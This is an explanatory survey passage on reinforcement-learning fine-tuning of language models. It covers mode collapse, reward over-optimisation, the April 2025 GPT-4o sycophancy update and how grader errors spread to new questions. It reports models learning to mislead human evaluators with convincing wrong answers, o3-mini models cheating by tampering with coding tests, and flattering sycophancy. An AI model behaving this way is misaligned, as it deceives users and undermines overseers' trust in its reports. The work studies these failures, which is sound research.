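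Some training runs fail more severely. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO plus either a KL penalty or a related penalty. Accuracy typically rose for a while, then dropped abruptly.

Huang and colleagues base their explanation on strategies, which they define as groups of answers that an update strengthens or weakens together. On one mathematics benchmark, these groups roughly matched recognisable solution methods. Under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers, they prove that if accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training will very likely move nearly all the probability for a prompt to one strategy. They also prove that a given accuracy on a varied test set requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They argue that training eventually leaves the model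 with fewer than this minimum, and accuracy then crashes.

They also track how closely the gradients from a batch of answers align, using an index that is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of answers when they are identical. The index rose before the crashes, as their account predicts, although other kinds of instability might also make gradients more alike. They argue that concentration need not cause a crash on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because the minimum applies only when the possible answers are varied.

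Mesh Learning, a proposed remedy, gives the model four suggested solution methods per problem during training and penalises any method that grows faster than the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after Mesh Learning and 43.3% after GRPO. Adding only the suggestions to GRPO left the score at 43.3%, so the penalty seems to matter. The AIME has only 30 problems, and with four attempts at each, the gap amounts to 16 correct attempts out of 120. With 128 attempts per problem, the reported gain was much larger, at 32.6 percentage points.

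### The objective, the optimiser or the annotators

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective causes the collapse. With a small β and equal rewards for correct answers, they argue, the optimal policy usually puts most of its probability on a few answers, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

The optimal policy keeps the reference model's probability ratios between equally rewarded answers. If the reference model favours one correct proof over another by 1,000 to 1, so does the optimal policy, and almost nobody will see the second proof. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar problem with rare but correct lines of reasoning.

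*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimal policy gives every answer a nonzero probability, and infers that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but that probability can be as low as one in a billion, so the policy could still give people nearly the same answer every time.

The objective can also favor varied outputs if the reward is designed to do so. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs such a reward for a target distribution with two separate peaks. The reward is positive for outputs the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often, so the optimal policy matches the target exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues apply a related idea in practice by rescaling rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial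 probability to every high-reward region. They report better diversity and performance in both language models and models that generate chemicals.

Other explanations attribute the different policy to the optimiser. Results from Lochab and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues fit here, since the policies they study become less varied even where the objective favours no output over another. An undated forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes an update that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement and stops reinforcing it once the network's predictions of future reward are consistent.

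A result from Huang and colleagues shows how closely the two explanations can be linked. They prove that even the optimum under a KL penalty puts nearly all its probability on one strategy if that strategy earns enough more than the next, relative to β. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, one solves a problem 70% of the time and the other 60%, and β is 0.01. A policy that can choose only the method should favour the first by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The exact optimum over full answers would keep only the successful attempts with each method, and so would use the two methods at odds of about 7 to 6. The same reward and β can therefore give near-total collapse or almost none, depending on whether the policy can choose only between methods or also between individual answers.

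A third possible cause is bias among the annotators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, and they find this bias in preference datasets. A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.1 · log π_ref(y) for typical text, and two responses have otherwise equal rewards. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy squares the odds between them under the reference model, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. At β = 0.01, it raises the odds to the 11th power, so 3 to 1 becomes about 177,000 to 1.

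Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to prompt the model to state probabilities for its answers, which requires no training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this on simple questions with several answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 87% of the possible answers if asked to state probabilities and 93% if simply asked for all of them. Llama 8B did about equally well with either prompt. The models can evidently still produce much of the variety when asked, but stating probabilities added little.

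Comparing the odds between two equally rewarded answers before and after training is a useful test. At the exact optimum, these odds would be the same as in the reference model, so if they have widened, the objective alone cannot be the cause. In Dymetman's example, the odds widened even though training used a KL penalty and the model could represent the optimum. Neither that example nor the graph and simulation experiments involved annotators, so the optimiser can cause collapse by itself.

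The evidence is less clear for large models. Rescaling rewards and reweighting advantages both restore some variety, but both also give rare correct answers larger updates, so these results don't show whether the objective or the optimiser causes the narrowing. Annotators' taste can't directly explain narrowing under a verifiable reward, though an earlier round of preference training may have influenced the reference model. In chat training all three causes probably contribute, and the Olmo comparison suggests that how much each contributes varies with the data.

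More variety does not always improve results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base did better in mathematics training with the usual KL penalty than with the swapped version, which spreads probability more widely. The paper suggests that the swapped version kept the policy too random.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Pass@k is also central to a dispute over what reinforcement learning teaches a model. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiable rewards raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts, sometimes below that of the original model. On this view, training sharpens the model, making solutions it could already produce more likely and creating few new ones.

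Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%. After training, it solves half the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other half. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, while pass@64 has fallen to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it solves fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each.

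Wang and colleagues' graph experiment supports the other side. Training on the model's own attempts improved its accuracy on pairs of nodes it had never seen, while further supervised training on the original routes lowered it. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, which supplied correct routes missing from the original data. The improvement in generalisation is real, but it was found in a one-layer model on an artificial task, and it does not show that the original model could never have found those routes.

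Mesh Learning's large gains at 128 attempts show that training need not reduce coverage as much as GRPO does. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities by itself, because a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the suggested methods. UCPO had no such help, and its gains at 64 attempts were smaller.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense training can only reweight what is already there. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and the original model applies each correctly 1% of the time, independently. It solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 64 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 90%, the model solves the combined problem 81% of the time. The original model would have had about a 63%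 chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts, so someone who allows that many could call the change sharpening, but under a limit of 64 attempts it is a new ability.

The coverage studies here used models with at most 7 billion parameters, most of them trained on about 10,000 problems or fewer. Longer training on problems of graded difficulty would give skills more chance to build on each other, but it would also give the policy more time to narrow.

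## How errors in the reward become habits of the policy

Reward models, judges and test suites all score some answers incorrectly. An isolated error distorts the policy's answers to one prompt, but an error that recurs, such as a small bonus for length on every prompt, can become a habit of the policy.

### How much a small error is worth

At the optimum, the odds between two answers depend on the difference in their rewards divided by β. Suppose each reward can be off by up to ε. In the worst case, one answer's reward is ε too high and the other's is ε too low, so the difference is off by 2ε and the log-odds by 2ε/β. The table gives the factor by which this error changes the odds.

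| Error in each score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 55 | 485 million |

A reward model with errors of 0.1 would look accurate by most standards, but errors in opposite directions can give one answer a false lead of 0.2 over another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead moves the predicted share of raters who prefer the answer from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.05, the same lead shifts two answers that are equally likely under the reference model to 98% and 2%. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would still be rare after a 55-fold increase, at about once in 18,000.

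*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a tiny change in reward can cause a large change in the best policy. The proof relies on ties. If two answers share the highest reward and the policy always gives the first, adding any positive amount to the second's reward makes it the only best answer, so the policy has to move all its probability there to remain optimal. A policy that splits its probability evenly among ten tied answers would have to move 90% of it if one answer's reward rose. The highest achievable reward hardly changes, so the shift would not be visible in a reward curve.

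This proof covers policies that maximise reward alone. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus removes the jump, but discusses the KL penalty only as a tie-breaker that favours answers close to the reference model. The formula for π* shows that the KL penalty removes the jump too, because the optimal probabilities vary smoothly with the rewards. Xu's bound for entropy also applies to the KL penalty. For a single prompt, reward errors of up to ε can move at most ε/(2β) of the probability. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.001 can move at most 1%, but for an error of 0.1 the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the change.

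With the penalty, the optimal policy changes gradually as the reward error grows, instead of jumping, though the change is sharper when β is small. Errors much smaller than β have little effect on the policy, but errors several times larger than β can shift nearly all of its probability. Xu's jump does apply to the optimum in the many reasoning runs that drop the penalty, though training may stop long before reaching it.

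The update rule can also magnify small differences, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four answers are all correct and one earns an extra 0.01 for its formatting, the advantages, and therefore the size of the update, are nearly the same as if only that answer had been correct.

Designers can use this on purpose. Xu points out that a small length penalty can select the shortest of many equally correct solutions. He also describes a "clever slacker", a model that gives correct answers but ignores formatting instructions because the reward covers only correctness. His theorem shows that such a policy can be optimal under the training reward but worse under the true reward. It doesn't explain why a model would stop following instructions it used to follow, since formatted and unformatted answers earn the same reward if they are equally correct.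 With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of formatted to unformatted answers. The decline must have another cause, such as a slight advantage for unformatted answers or drift from sampling noise.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

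One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses rooms at random. If it can, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter.

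Their main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Ranking the individual answers correctly is not enough. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Switching from always answering B to answering C 40% of the time and A 60% of the time raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.8.

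The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small region in which every probability can vary freely. The policies that score well on the proxy form such a set, and so do the policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Limiting the divergence can reduce the damage from a faulty reward, but neither restriction can make the reward unhackable.

The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies the wrong way round, even if the difference is negligible or training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem rules out a general assurance of safety, but researchers have to find out by experiment how soon a given proxy fails.

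### The over-optimisation curve

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

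The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d · (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Setting the derivative, a − b ln d − b, to zero puts the peak at

d = exp( a/b − 1 )

where the gold score equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the peak is at d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20, and the gold score there is 1.8. At a divergence of about 148 the policy is no better than when it started. Whatever the constants, the formula predicts that all the gains are gone at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

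Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, followed a slightly different curve, d · (a − bd). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve fits well but has no derivation, and they note that it probably fails very close to the starting point.

Larger reward models gave a smaller b and so a later, higher peak. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, though the experiments compared only two policy sizes. Most policies were trained without an explicit KL penalty. Adding one acted like early stopping. The policy ended at a smaller divergence, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. The paper warns that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

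Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward keeps rising at half the rate of the proxy score. For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to become misleading as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They also note that a gold model can't reveal cases in which people's recorded choices differ from what they want, so the experiment leaves out one source of over-optimisation.

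*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the result to DPO and related methods. It fitted the same curve, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

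√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning starts from picking the best of n random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best of n draws exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and choosing it costs a divergence of roughly log n. That gives the √K part. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of the data can only find the best among those. Extra divergence beyond about log M then buys nothing.

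They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable gain by 22%.

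Neither formula has been fully tested on human judgement. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model, without running reinforcement learning, and their labels came from a model too. Their theorem gives an upper bound that levels off, so it doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

### The reward model falls behind the policy

A reward model is trained on answers that usually come from the fine-tuned model, and it becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from those answers.

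*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more of the same comparisons may not fix a reward model's errors. The model can't represent human judgement exactly, so training has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. Standard training favours the kinds of answer that the initial policy gives often. Even with unlimited data, it finds the best approximation for those answers, which is generally not the best one for the answers the policy gives later.

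For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that. If the initial policy writes 50 to 150 words and the reward model can only fit a straight line to length, every comparison supports "longer is better", and more comparisons from the same policy would not correct this. The reward model would then score a 400-word answer above a 200-word one, and the updates would push the policy past 200 words, where longer answers are scored higher but people like them less.

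The direct remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add b · d · ln k to the final gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 4.3 at the same total distance. This figure is idealised, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to stop holding when the rounds become very short.

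Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit without new labels by reusing the old comparisons and giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If the current policy gives each answer in a pair ten times as often as the initial policy did, the pair's weight is 100. They refit the reward model with these weights, then continue training the policy, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

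On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, summaries from standard PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a gold reward model. With three rounds of reward modelling, they won 73.6% of the time. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 or 4 percentage points.

The reweighting may not account for most of the improvement. In a separate experiment with one run per setup, PPO scored 59.6%, and moving only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. Also refitting the reward model once gave 68.6%, and a further round gave 71.7%. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into about 1.005. The experiments support updating the training setup as the policy changes, but it remains unclear how much better the refitted reward models were.

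### Length, agreement and persuasion

An error in the reward becomes a habit when it is tied to a feature the policy can easily vary. Length is the simplest such feature. Gao and colleagues reported that optimised policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on length. This suggests that a policy can exploit several features, and that length is only the easiest.

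Agreement with the user is harder to spot, because agreeing is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In one test, when the user questioned the assistant's answer and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

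They then looked for the cause in the training signal. Across about 15,000 human comparisons, an answer's agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain truthful one for 95% of the common misconceptions tested. When the truthful answer also explained the error helpfully, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

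Such a preference doesn't have to be strong, since a 55% majority for the agreeable answer is enough to produce the 55-fold change in odds at β = 0.05. But reward doesn't fully explain sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some before reinforcement learning began, and stronger optimisation increased only some forms of it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 current models still endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair it. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. A reward built from such ratings would favour replies that make people less willing to repair their conflicts.

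Some errors survive because evaluators can't detect them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

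Nobody had asked the models to mislead, but a grader that accepts convincing wrong answers gives them the same reward as correct ones. If convincing errors are easier to produce than correct solutions, training will produce them more often. The time limit matters because evaluators with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more mistakes. Xu cites this work as evidence of a policy jump, but a gradual shift towards whatever evaluators accept would produce the same figures.

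Automated checks can have similar gaps. In experiments Xu recounts, OpenAI's o3-mini models increasingly learned to cheat on coding tasks when the grader could not detect tampering with the tests, but not when a stronger grader penalised cheating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

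The episode is useful because OpenAI described the training behind it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's first statement lacked detail but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o, each using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The weights on those signals help determine which behaviour the training reinforces.

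The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* (2025), said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how much changing the weights can matter. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 lower than the honest one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, this change raises the odds of flattery under the optimal policy about 400-fold, even though each signal's scores stay the same. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

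OpenAI ran three kinds of check before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, showed no problem, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) recounts that their instructions concerned tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how different users react to different versions, users liked the new model, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

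The A/B tests were a weak safeguard against this fault because they measured whether users liked the model in the short term, which is close to what the new reward signal measured. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty should do well on both. The unease some testers felt was more independent evidence, and OpenAI later acknowledged it should have paid more attention to the testers.

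To limit the behaviour quickly, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It then restored the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to revise its training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. Its second account added that sycophancy tests would become part of the approval process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when other metrics looked good.

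Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't yet understand all the ways it can go wrong. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI concluded that it had not fully recognised how many people now relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a pleasing reply can do more harm than when someone asks about spreadsheets.

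OpenAI's account of the cause is plausible and fits the earlier research, but no outsider can verify it. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, remembered details about users and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. It has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

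## How rewarded behaviour spreads beyond the cases that were rewarded

Reinforcement learning scores only answers to the training prompts, but it changes the model's behaviour on other prompts too, because one set of parameters produces every answer. For a single small update, a formula gives the size of this effect. If training reinforces answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to a new prompt x′ changes by approximately

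η · A · [ ∇ log π(y|x) ] · [ ∇ log π(y′|x′) ]

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and each bracket is a gradient, a list of how strongly each parameter affects that answer's log-probability. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products gives their overlap. Suppose a network has three parameters. The first affects only the answer to x, the second affects only the answer to x′, and the third affects both. If the gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), their overlap is 1. The first gradient's overlap with itself is 2, so the log-probability of the answer to the new prompt x′ changes half as much as that of the answer to the trained prompt x.

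In a large network, the overlaps change throughout training. The formula explains why behaviour spreads, but finding out how far it spreads in a real run takes experiments.

### Single answers and kinds of question

Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) measured how rewarded behaviour spreads in 814 training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps, usually on 750 questions, and the tests used about 750 others.

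The graders included an answer key, five language-model judges that were about the students' size and were not given a reference answer, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of the five smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the students learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. One judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

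A grader's verdicts on individual answers hardly affected how the students answered new questions. One artificial grader used a hash function to pick 35% of all wrong answers, effectively at random, and rewarded them. After training, 83% to 85% of the students' wrong answers to training questions were ones the grader rewarded. On new questions the figure was 35% to 36%, which is what chance would give.

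Correct verdicts carried over little better. For a baseline, Yue and Vance had the untrained student answer each question 32 times and abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least. They matched its abstention rate to the trained student's. On a 100-point scale, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and students trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred. Learning that a particular answer about Kazakhstan is right gives a model little help with a question about a novelist. Training still reduces the number of attempts needed per question from 32 to one.

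Verdicts that followed a pattern across questions had a much larger effect. The 750 training questions from one dataset included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. Yue and Vance then tested the trained models on a separate list of former states. Llama had named 187 of these capitals correctly before training, and afterwards it refused to answer questions about 98% of them. It still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals.

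Yue and Vance tested whether the 12 verdicts caused this by copying a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changing only its verdicts on those 12 answers. They did this with a strict grader and with a lenient one that accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

| Grader | Rejected, out of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | not tested |
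| Lenient | 12 | 90% | not tested |
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |

The lenient comparison is the clearest evidence that rejecting the 12 answers caused the refusals. Each of the three runs with those answers rejected refused at least 79% of the capitals, compared with at most 13% in each of the three runs with them accepted.

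This can happen in a version of the three-parameter network where each question has its own parameter, all former-state capitals share another, and the sum of the two sets the log-odds of refusing. The log-odds start at −3, a 5% chance. Each rejected answer adds 0.6 to both parameters, and each accepted answer subtracts 0.6. If the grader rejects six answers out of 12, the shared parameter ends where it began, and the chance of refusing a question about an unseen capital stays at 5%. If it rejects 11 and accepts one, the shared parameter rises by 6, and that chance becomes 95%.

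This would also explain why the students went further than their judges. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The students it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The sketch doesn't explain why four rejections out of 12 were enough for Llama, though the strict grader's many other rejections probably made refusing more likely in general.

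Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grading error by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| What determined the grader's errors | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| A hash of the question and answer | 1% |
| A random half of each type of question | 4% |
| The wrong answers that one particular judge accepted | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections | 17% to 27% |
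| Long answers | 67% |
| Visible types of question | 77% to 87% |

Errors spread when they depend on a feature the model can detect in a new question or in its own answer. This helps explain why writing long answers could become a general habit in the experiments on reward models.

### A loss that ordinary metrics miss

Training changed whether the models answered much more than it changed what they could answer. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama models trained with the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94% of the former states whose capitals they had refused to give.

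Overall accuracy and abstention rates would not have revealed the problem. With the lenient grader, the models that refused 90% of the questions about former-state capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, while those that refused 5% abstained on 8%. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, so abstaining on all of them could raise the overall rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, which changes on other questions could easily hide.

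Strict judges didn't make students refuse more often overall than random rejection at the same rate did. Per 100 new questions, students trained with the judges refused to give 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejection. The judges mainly changed which answers the students refused to give. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected many of the same correct answers.

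Training without a judge can also avoid the loss. Yue and Vance rewarded a student for giving the answer that at least 20 of its 32 attempts from before training agreed on, and for abstaining when no answer reached 20. Students trained this way earned nearly the same reward on new questions as those trained with the answer key, and refused only about 10% of the former-state capitals. The method worked less well for Qwen on one dataset, where the model often gave the same wrong answer in many of its attempts, so a developer needs some labelled questions to set the cutoff.

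These experiments cover short factual answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained through small add-on weights under a KL penalty. Most settings had between two and six runs. The lost categories came from one dataset, and a test on a refusal task was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on categories. The experiments show that a few consistent verdicts can remove a category of answers, but they do not show how often this happens when a large assistant is trained.

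### The goblins in ChatGPT

Metaphors and other features of style have many opportunities to spread because they can appear in answers to almost any question. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

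Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. "Nerdy" responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference without any fault in training.

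OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions increased with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, a matching rise without it would have been from 0.01% to 0.03%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

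Reused training data may then have strengthened the habit. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some highly rated answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers may in turn be used for later training. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

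Direct measurements in the investigation showed that the mentions were concentrated, that the reward favoured them, that they rose in parallel with and without the prompt, and that they appeared in later training data. It is a plausible inference that the reward caused the wider rise and that reused data amplified it, but OpenAI did not report comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward. Some other change during training might have increased mentions both with and without the prompt.

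Mentions of the creatures fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this is also hard to interpret. Two thirds of the mentions had come from that personality, so they would probably have fallen even if the model's other habits had stayed the same. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, never had the personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the account of reused data.

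OpenAI has since removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid those words. If future models use them less, that would support the overall explanation, but it would not show how much the reward and the data each contributed, because OpenAI changed both together.

### From gaming tests to broader misconduct

More seriously, a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests may also behave badly in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

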